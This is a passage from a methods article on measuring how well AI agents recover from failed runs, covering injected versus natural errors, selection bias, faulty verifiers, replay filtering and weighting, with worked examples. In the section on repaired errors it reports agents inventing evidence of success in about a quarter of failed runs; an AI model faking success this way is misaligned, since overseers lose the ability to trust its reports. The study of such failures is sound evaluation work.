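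Matching the depth is difficult because the source model, which did not notice its own error during the recorded steps, may notice the injected one immediately and fix it. If the experimenter drops those runs, only the injected errors that the model missed remain, which makes the two kinds of error look more alike than they are. Comparing the two kinds right after the error avoids this problem. At greater depths, the experimenter should report how many injected errors the source model fixed.

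A fourth copy could test the effect of the agent's reasoning by keeping the wrong action from the first copy but removing the thoughts that led to it. The machine would be in the same state in both copies, so any difference in recovery would come from the history. In the web service example, this would show how much harm the agent's false assumption about the configuration file does in addition to the harm from overwriting the file.

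The experiment should test recovery with the source model and several others, since the gap in knowledge that led to the source model's error may also hinder its recovery. By the conventional calculation in the previous section, detecting a 10-point difference near a 50% success rate takes about 390 independent runs for each kind of error. Matching should reduce this number somewhat. AndroidFlux has 392 cases, and a test set of that size could be enough to compare natural and injected errors for one model, but not for each error type separately.

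If the models ranked the same on natural and injected errors, injected errors would be good enough for comparing models, even if the recovery rates were too high. If the ranking changed, a model's score on injected errors would not reliably predict how well it recovers from real failures.

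## Which failures enter the test set, and how that biases the result

Experimenters can't choose which tasks real failures occur on, as they can with injected errors. A source model fails more often on hard tasks, so hard tasks make up a larger share of its failures than of the original benchmark. The choice of source model, faulty verifiers and the replay check also change the mix. Any of these can change a recovery rate or the ranking of the models, even if the agents are equally good at recovering.

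### Hard tasks supply most of the failures

Suppose a source model attempts every task equally often and solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$. The number of failures that the task supplies is then proportional to $1-p_i$. If the recovering model solves task $i$ in a fresh run with probability $q_i$, its expected fresh success rate on the collected tasks is

$$\bar q_{\text{collected}}=\frac{\sum_i q_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i(1-p_i)}$$

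Take a benchmark of 50 easy and 50 hard tasks. The source model has an 80% chance of solving each easy task and a 10% chance of solving each hard one. For the recovering model, the chances are 90% and 30%, so its fresh success rate on the whole benchmark is 60%. If the source model attempts each task once, it fails about 10 easy tasks and 45 hard ones. On that mix, the recovering model's fresh success rate is

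$$\frac{10\times 0.9+45\times 0.3}{55}=40.9\%$$

The score has dropped by 19 points before any failure has done damage. If continuations from the failures then succeed 30% of the time, the correct comparison is with 40.9%, which gives a drop of about a quarter. Comparing with 60% would wrongly suggest that the failures halved the chance of success. The 57% fall on Recovery-Bench may need the same correction, because Letta does not specify which tasks its fresh average covers.

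The size of the bias depends on how far the two models find the same tasks hard:

$$\bar q-\bar q_{\text{collected}}=\frac{\text{Cov}(p,q)}{1-\bar p}$$

Here $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ are the two models' average success rates on the whole benchmark. If the models' strengths were unrelated, the covariance would be zero and there would be no bias.

Selection can also change how models rank. Suppose a second recovering model solves 70% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones. Both models solve 60% of the whole benchmark, but the second model's fresh success rate on the collected tasks is 53.6%, 12.7 points higher than the first's. It would probably lead in a recovery test too, simply because it is better at hard tasks.

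Data from Shen and colleagues make it possible to measure this effect. Their main agent, which used the open model Qwen3.6-27B, attempted each of 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks eight times.

| Successful runs out of 8 | Tasks | Failed runs they supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 224 |
| 1 | 8 | 56 |
| 2 to 6 | 21 | 84 |
| 7 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 77 | 0 |

The 28 tasks that the agent never solved are 19% of the benchmark but supply 59% of the failures. The agent succeeded in 68% of all runs, but if we pick a failed run at random and then pick one of the other seven runs on the same task, the second run succeeds only 17% of the time. An experimenter who compared recovery from these failures with the overall 68% would wrongly attribute a gap of about 50 points to damage from the failed run, when it comes from the difficulty of the tasks.

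### Weak and strong source models

When an experimenter pools failures from several models, the weaker models contribute more of them. If one model fails 70 of 100 runs and another fails 20 of 100, 78% of the failures come from the weaker model. The imbalance is milder in the Terminal-Bench runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated. Their 21 combinations of model and harness had success rates from 19% to 45%, so with equal numbers of runs, the weakest combination would contribute about 1.5 times as many failures as the strongest.

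A pooled test set therefore contains mostly weaker models' mistakes, and these may also have done more damage. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a test for robot-control models, has 2,178 failure scenarios from six models. In its analysis, models unable to recover tend to repeat a failed action, which often makes the situation worse.

However, a weak source model fails easy tasks as well as hard ones, so its failures represent the benchmark better. The table extends the invented example to three source models, with the same recovering model throughout.

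| Source model | Easy tasks solved (%) | Hard tasks solved (%) | Share of failures from hard tasks (%) | Recovering model's fresh success on the collected tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 | 0 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
| Medium | 80 | 10 | 81.8 | 40.9 |
| Strong | 95 | 30 | 93.3 | 34.0 |

With the weak source model, the fresh success rate stays close to the 60% for the whole benchmark, so the set of tasks is more representative than with a strong one. However, a strong source model's mistakes are closer to those of current agents.

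Strong models also produce few failures. At a success rate of $p$, collecting one failure takes $1/(1-p)$ runs on average, which is 20 runs at 95% and 100 runs at 99%. The number of usable failures can be much smaller. The 1,200 runs by Shen and colleagues included 380 failures, but only 47 remained after they restricted the tasks, sampled the runs and dropped those that did not replay. That is about one usable failure for every 26 runs, even though the agent failed almost a third of the time. Harder tasks would produce more failures, but the results would then apply only to harder tasks.

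### Giving each model its own failures

An experimenter can avoid other models' mistakes by having each model continue its own failed runs, but then each model takes a different test. In this invented example, the stronger model recovers better from both kinds of failure:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on easy tasks | 25 | 2 |
| Failures on hard tasks | 45 | 25 |
| Recovery on easy tasks (%) | 60 | 65 |
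| Recovery on hard tasks (%) | 20 | 25 |
| Overall recovery rate (%) | 34.3 | 28.0 |

The stronger model still has the lower overall rate, because nearly all its failures are on hard tasks. If both kinds of task counted equally, it would lead by 45% to 40%.

Shen and colleagues also tested a weaker agent, which used Qwen3.5-9B. It never solved 65 of the 150 tasks, while the main agent never solved 28. The same selection rule chose 60 failures from 33 tasks for the weaker agent and 58 failures from 21 tasks for the main one. Restarting at the point chosen from the measurements raised expected success by 5 points for the weaker agent and 13 for the main one. Shen and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the fact that a fresh start helps little when an agent solves few tasks. The difference in tasks between the two sets of failures may also have contributed.

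Bang and colleagues built cases from each model's successful runs, and the mix of tasks varied just as much between models. Spreadsheet tasks make up 27% of the final OSWorld cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

### Broken tasks and faulty verifiers

A task is broken if the verifier rejects correct solutions, for example because it looks for a file name that isn't in the instructions. Agents always fail such tasks, so broken tasks make up a larger share of failed runs than of all tasks. Suppose 5 of 100 tasks are broken and the source model fails 20% of the other 95. It then produces 24 failures, of which 5, or 21%, come from broken tasks. No model can recover from those, so the recovery rate can't exceed 79%. A model that recovers from half of the other failures will score 40%.

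The problem grows as source models improve. If the source model fails only 5% of the sound tasks, about half of its failures come from broken tasks.

Repeated failure doesn't prove that a task is broken. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time still has a 43% chance of failing it eight times in a row. The 28 unsolved tasks in the data from Shen and colleagues could therefore be broken, impossible for that agent or just very hard.

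A verifier can also accept failed runs. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) corrected the success checks in three simulated robot benchmarks and rescored the same runs. On one task, the X-VLA model's success rate fell from 95% to 20%, while the LingBot-VA model kept all its successes. An experimenter using the original check would have collected 5 failures from every 100 X-VLA runs on that task, instead of 80. On another benchmark, the corrected check raised success rates overall, so some runs that the original check marked as failures had actually succeeded and had nothing to repair.

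The ranking of the models stayed the same on all three benchmarks. So a verifier may be good enough to rank models on fresh runs but still produce a poor collection of failures, because a recovery test depends on the verdict for each individual run.

### Failures that cannot be restored

Excluding failures that don't replay biases the test set toward simple, repeatable environments. If the agent succeeds on task $i$ with probability $p_i$, and its failures replay with probability $r_i$, the task's share of the test set is proportional to $(1-p_i)r_i$. The replay probability $r_i$ should be high when the agent edits files with fixed commands, and lower when it works across several applications or depends on when windows open.

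For example, suppose half of all failures come from a simple environment, where 95% of failures replay and agents recover from 40%. The other half come from a complex environment, where 50% replay and agents recover from 20%. The true recovery rate is 30%, but the rate measured on the failures that replay is 33.1%, because about two thirds of them come from the simple environment.

Long runs are not always the most likely to be dropped. Shen and colleagues dropped a run as soon as one replayed step differed from the recording, and 47 of 64 selected failures passed. Of the runs that reached the step limit, 90% passed. Among runs that ended with a submitted answer, 71% of the shorter ones and 60% of the longer ones passed. Most mismatches came from commands whose output varies, such as those that print random tokens or list items in an unpredictable order. Shen and colleagues suggest that runs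 at the step limit rarely got as far as such commands.

Some of the dropped runs were replaced with others of the same type, but the share of runs at the step limit still rose from 31% to 38%. This affects the measured benefit of restarting, which was 13 points with the step-limit runs included and 17 points without them.

A strict check on replayed runs can remove an entire domain from the test set. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested whether replayed customer-service runs received their original scores. This was true of all 100 telecom runs, 116 of 120 retail runs and 80 of 100 airline runs. The study gives no recoverability figure for the airline domain. It classed 87.4% of telecom cases and 63.3% of retail cases as recoverable, so an average over domains depends heavily on which domains pass the check.

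With failures from real users, an experimenter would not have to rely on benchmark tasks, but would have to rebuild the users' environments. *Trace2Eval* (2026) rebuilt them for coding agents, using the files and software mentioned in recorded sessions. Reviewers accepted 82.6% of the rebuilt workspaces, and the rest may well have been the more complicated ones.

Incomplete runs cause a similar loss. Zhao and colleagues planned 5,040 runs on 240 tasks, but 1,197 ended abnormally or never finished. They kept only the 89 tasks that had runs from all 21 combinations of model and harness. A task has a 65% chance of passing such a filter if each run finishes 98% of the time, but only an 11% chance if each run finishes 90% of the time. The remaining runs are spread fairly evenly over tasks that Terminal-Bench rates as easy, medium and hard, but this doesn't rule out a bias towards stable environments.

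### Errors that the source model repaired

Collecting only failed runs also leaves out every error that the agent repaired before completing the task. Zhao and colleagues found at least one repaired error in 71% of their 610 successful runs, or about 433 runs. They also annotated 1,184 failed runs. If each of those contains at least one error, about 27% of all runs with errors ended in success.

The 71% figure includes any observable mistake, so probably many of the repaired errors were minor. But the median repair in a successful run took five steps, which suggests that some repairs needed more than retyping a command.

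Leaving out repaired errors biases the recovery rate in the same way as leaving out solved tasks. If the source model recovers from error $j$ with probability $v_j$, the error enters the test set in proportion to $1-v_j$. When the same model continues from these errors, its expected recovery rate is

$$\frac{\sum_j v_j(1-v_j)}{\sum_j(1-v_j)}$$

Suppose half of a model's errors are mild, with a 90% chance of recovery, and half are serious, with a 20% chance. The model recovers from 55% of all its errors. A test set built only from failed runs contains the errors it didn't recover from the first time, and it recovers from only 27.8% of those when it tries again. That lower figure is correct for the errors in the test set, but not for the model's errors in general.

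Failed runs also have unusual histories. About three quarters of both successful and failed runs contained a visible sign of an error. Among runs with such a sign, agents responded to at least one while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. In 26% of all failed runs, the agent invented evidence of success, usually after recovery was no longer possible. A recovering model that takes over at the end of a failed run may therefore inherit invented evidence as well as the original error. If it takes over right after the error, it avoids most of the invented evidence, but the test set still contains only errors that the source model didn't repair.

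*AgentRoboCritic* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, analysed every failed action in 1,989 runs, whatever the outcome, so its sample includes errors that the agents repaired. The agents recovered from 57.7% of the failed actions. The recovery rate is 60.7% when averaged by run, which gives a run with many failures the same weight as a run with few.

Repaired errors are harder to find because the verifier marks the run as a success. Language models tend to report errors that did no harm. Shen and colleagues gave their judges ten successful runs without revealing the outcome, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in eight of them. Claude Opus 5.5, following the same procedure as a human annotator, reported none, and the human reported one. If an experimenter adds many harmless steps to the test set as "repaired errors", the recovery rate will be too high.

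### Fresh runs on the same tasks

The most direct correction for task difficulty is to run the recovering model afresh on the collected tasks, giving each task the same weight on both sides. If a share $w_i$ of the failures comes from task $i$, the average damage is

$$\sum_i w_i(q_i-V_i)$$

where $V_i$ is the success rate of continuations from the failures on that task. A hard task lowers both $q_i$ and $V_i$, so its difficulty largely cancels out. The result still describes the collected mix of tasks, though. It does not show how much damage failures do on a typical task.

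*VRL-Bench* (2026) used this kind of control to test whether a memory of earlier attempts helps agents. All methods started from the same set of failed first attempts. Without memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash later completed 76 of 157 failed tasks on MiniWoB, a set of simple web tasks, but only 6 of 61 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. GLM-4.7-FlashX completed 129 of 241 failed MiniWoB tasks without memory and 121 with a memory method called Reflexion. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found in a robot experiment that 43.2% of failed runs on one task succeeded when simply repeated, compared with 63.5% after correction.

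The fresh runs should be separate from those used to collect the failures. If the source model is also the recovering model, reusing the original runs makes its fresh success rate too low, because a task is collected only if at least one of those runs failed. In the data from Shen and colleagues, the rate would fall from 17% to 15%. With only two runs per task, it would fall by half.

Reuse can also make a remedy look more effective than it is. Shen and colleagues chose restart points partly because the earlier fresh runs suggested that restarting would work there. The predicted success rate based on those runs was 45%, but the rate in 240 new runs was 39%. The drop could be due to chance, although one would expect a drop when restart points are chosen this way.

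### Equal numbers and weights

Another approach is to let each task supply the same number of failures. This works better when the source model attempts each task several times, because easy tasks then have more chances to enter. In the original example, with one failure from every task that has any, the bias shrinks as follows:

| Source runs per task | Chance that an easy task enters (%) | Recovering model's fresh success on the collected tasks (%) |
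|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40.9 |
| 2 | 36 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 59 | 52.3 |
| 8 | 83 | 57.3 |

With eight runs, the result is close to the 60% for the whole benchmark. Taking equal numbers of failures from each task helps less on SWE-bench Verified. Taking one failure from each of the 73 tasks that had any would reduce never-solved tasks' share of the test set from 59% to 38%, but the set would still omit the 77 tasks that Shen and colleagues' agent always solved.

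An experimenter can also keep all the failures and give each a weight of $1/(1-p_i)$. In the example, each of the 10 easy failures gets a weight of 5 and each of the 45 hard ones gets a weight of 1.11. The two groups then count equally, which restores the 60%.

In practice, the experimenter has to estimate $p_i$ from a few runs. If a task fails $f$ times in $n$ runs, each failure gets a weight of $n/f$, so the task's total weight is $f\times n/f=n$, the same for every task with at least one failure. Weighting with estimates from the same runs is therefore identical to averaging within each task first, and it also leaves out tasks that never failed.

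Weights based on more accurate estimates break down when $p_i$ is close to 1. A failure on a task that the source model solves 99% of the time gets a weight of 100, so one unusual run can dominate the result. The number of equally weighted failures that would give roughly the same precision is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

where $w$ is the weight of each failure. With 99 failures of weight 1 and one of weight 100, this comes to about 4. If $p_i=1$, there is no failure to weight at all. The experimenter can cap the weights, which makes the result more stable but brings back some of the bias.

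Weighting also requires a record of which failure each continuation came from. When Xu and colleagues shuffled these links without changing any response's overall results, 8% to 13% of the conclusions about individual cases changed.

None of these weights makes one model's mistakes representative of another's. In principle, an experimenter could weight each recorded run by how likely the other model is to produce it. Gonuguntla explains that this fails for long runs because the weight is a product over all the steps, and a model that writes free text may have almost no chance of producing another's exact commands. If the other model were half as likely as the original model to choose each recorded action, a 50-step run would get a weight of about $10^{-15}$.

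Whether to weight failures equally depends on the purpose of the test. *LIBERO-RECOVER* keeps its failures in the proportions in which they occurred, and severe ones are less common. FSR-Bench, another robot test, introduced in *CARE* (2026), runs 100 trials for each combination of task and difficulty level. Natural proportions are better for predicting how often recovery will succeed with similar source models, while equal numbers are better for comparing how models handle each kind of failure.

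### Excluding tasks with only one outcome

Using only tasks with both successful and failed runs is an easy check for broken tasks, because at least one run has satisfied the verifier. *VERSE* (2026), a method for improving harnesses, used about 300 such programming tasks in its replay study. Shen and colleagues were stricter, keeping only tasks that the agent solved two to six times out of eight. They argue that other failures reveal little about where a run went wrong, because an agent that almost never solves a task has little chance of success to lose, and if it nearly always solves the task, most continuations succeed.

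This filter can reverse the bias. With two source runs per task, the probability of one success and one failure is $2p_i(1-p_i)$, which is 32% for an easy task and 18% for a hard one in the original example. The recovering model's fresh success rate is 68.4% on the selected tasks, compared with 60% on the whole benchmark.

The filter also misses some faults. A verifier that accepts some wrong solutions can produce both outcomes on a task that no agent has really solved, so some tasks still need a human audit like the one by Li and colleagues. If auditing every task costs too much, it is best to start with the tasks that all source models fail.

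### Comparing every source with every recovering model

To separate the difficulty of a model's failures from its ability to recover, every model has to continue the failures of every other model as well as its own. The following recovery rates are invented:

| Failures from | Model A recovers (%) | Model B recovers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 22 |
| Model B | 50 | 36 |

If each model faced only its own failures, B would lead by 36% to 20%. In the full table, A's failures are harder for both models, and A does much better on B's failures. The models also do 8 percentage points worse on their own failures, recovering on average from 28% of them, compared with 36% of each other's. These averages weight both sources equally, so the number of failures each model supplies doesn't affect them.

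The number of runs needed grows with the square of the number of models. Five models make 25 combinations of the model that failed and the model that continues, so 100 continuations for each would take 2,500 runs. Letta has several models continue one model's failed runs, Shen and colleagues have each model continue only its own, and Bu and colleagues pool the failed runs from all their sources.

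The main test sets differ widely in how they limit selection bias:

| Test set or study | Source of the failures | Steps that limit selection bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery-Bench (Letta) | One weak model | None described |
| GUI-RobustEval (Bu and colleagues) | 12 agents, pooled | None for task difficulty |
| SWE-Residual (Li and colleagues) | Models other than the one tested | Fresh runs on the same tasks, equal weight per task, human audit of the tests |
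| Shen and colleagues | Each agent's own runs | Eight fresh runs per task, only tasks with mixed results, at most three failures per task |
| AndroidFlux (Lim and colleagues) | Several phone agents | Comparison with runs from just before the error |

Lim and colleagues also included error-free states in a smaller set for training and testing models that judge recovery actions. Of its 100 restored states, 72 contain an error and 28 come from runs that were still on course. An agent that treats every inherited state as broken could do well on the 72 and still damage the other 28.
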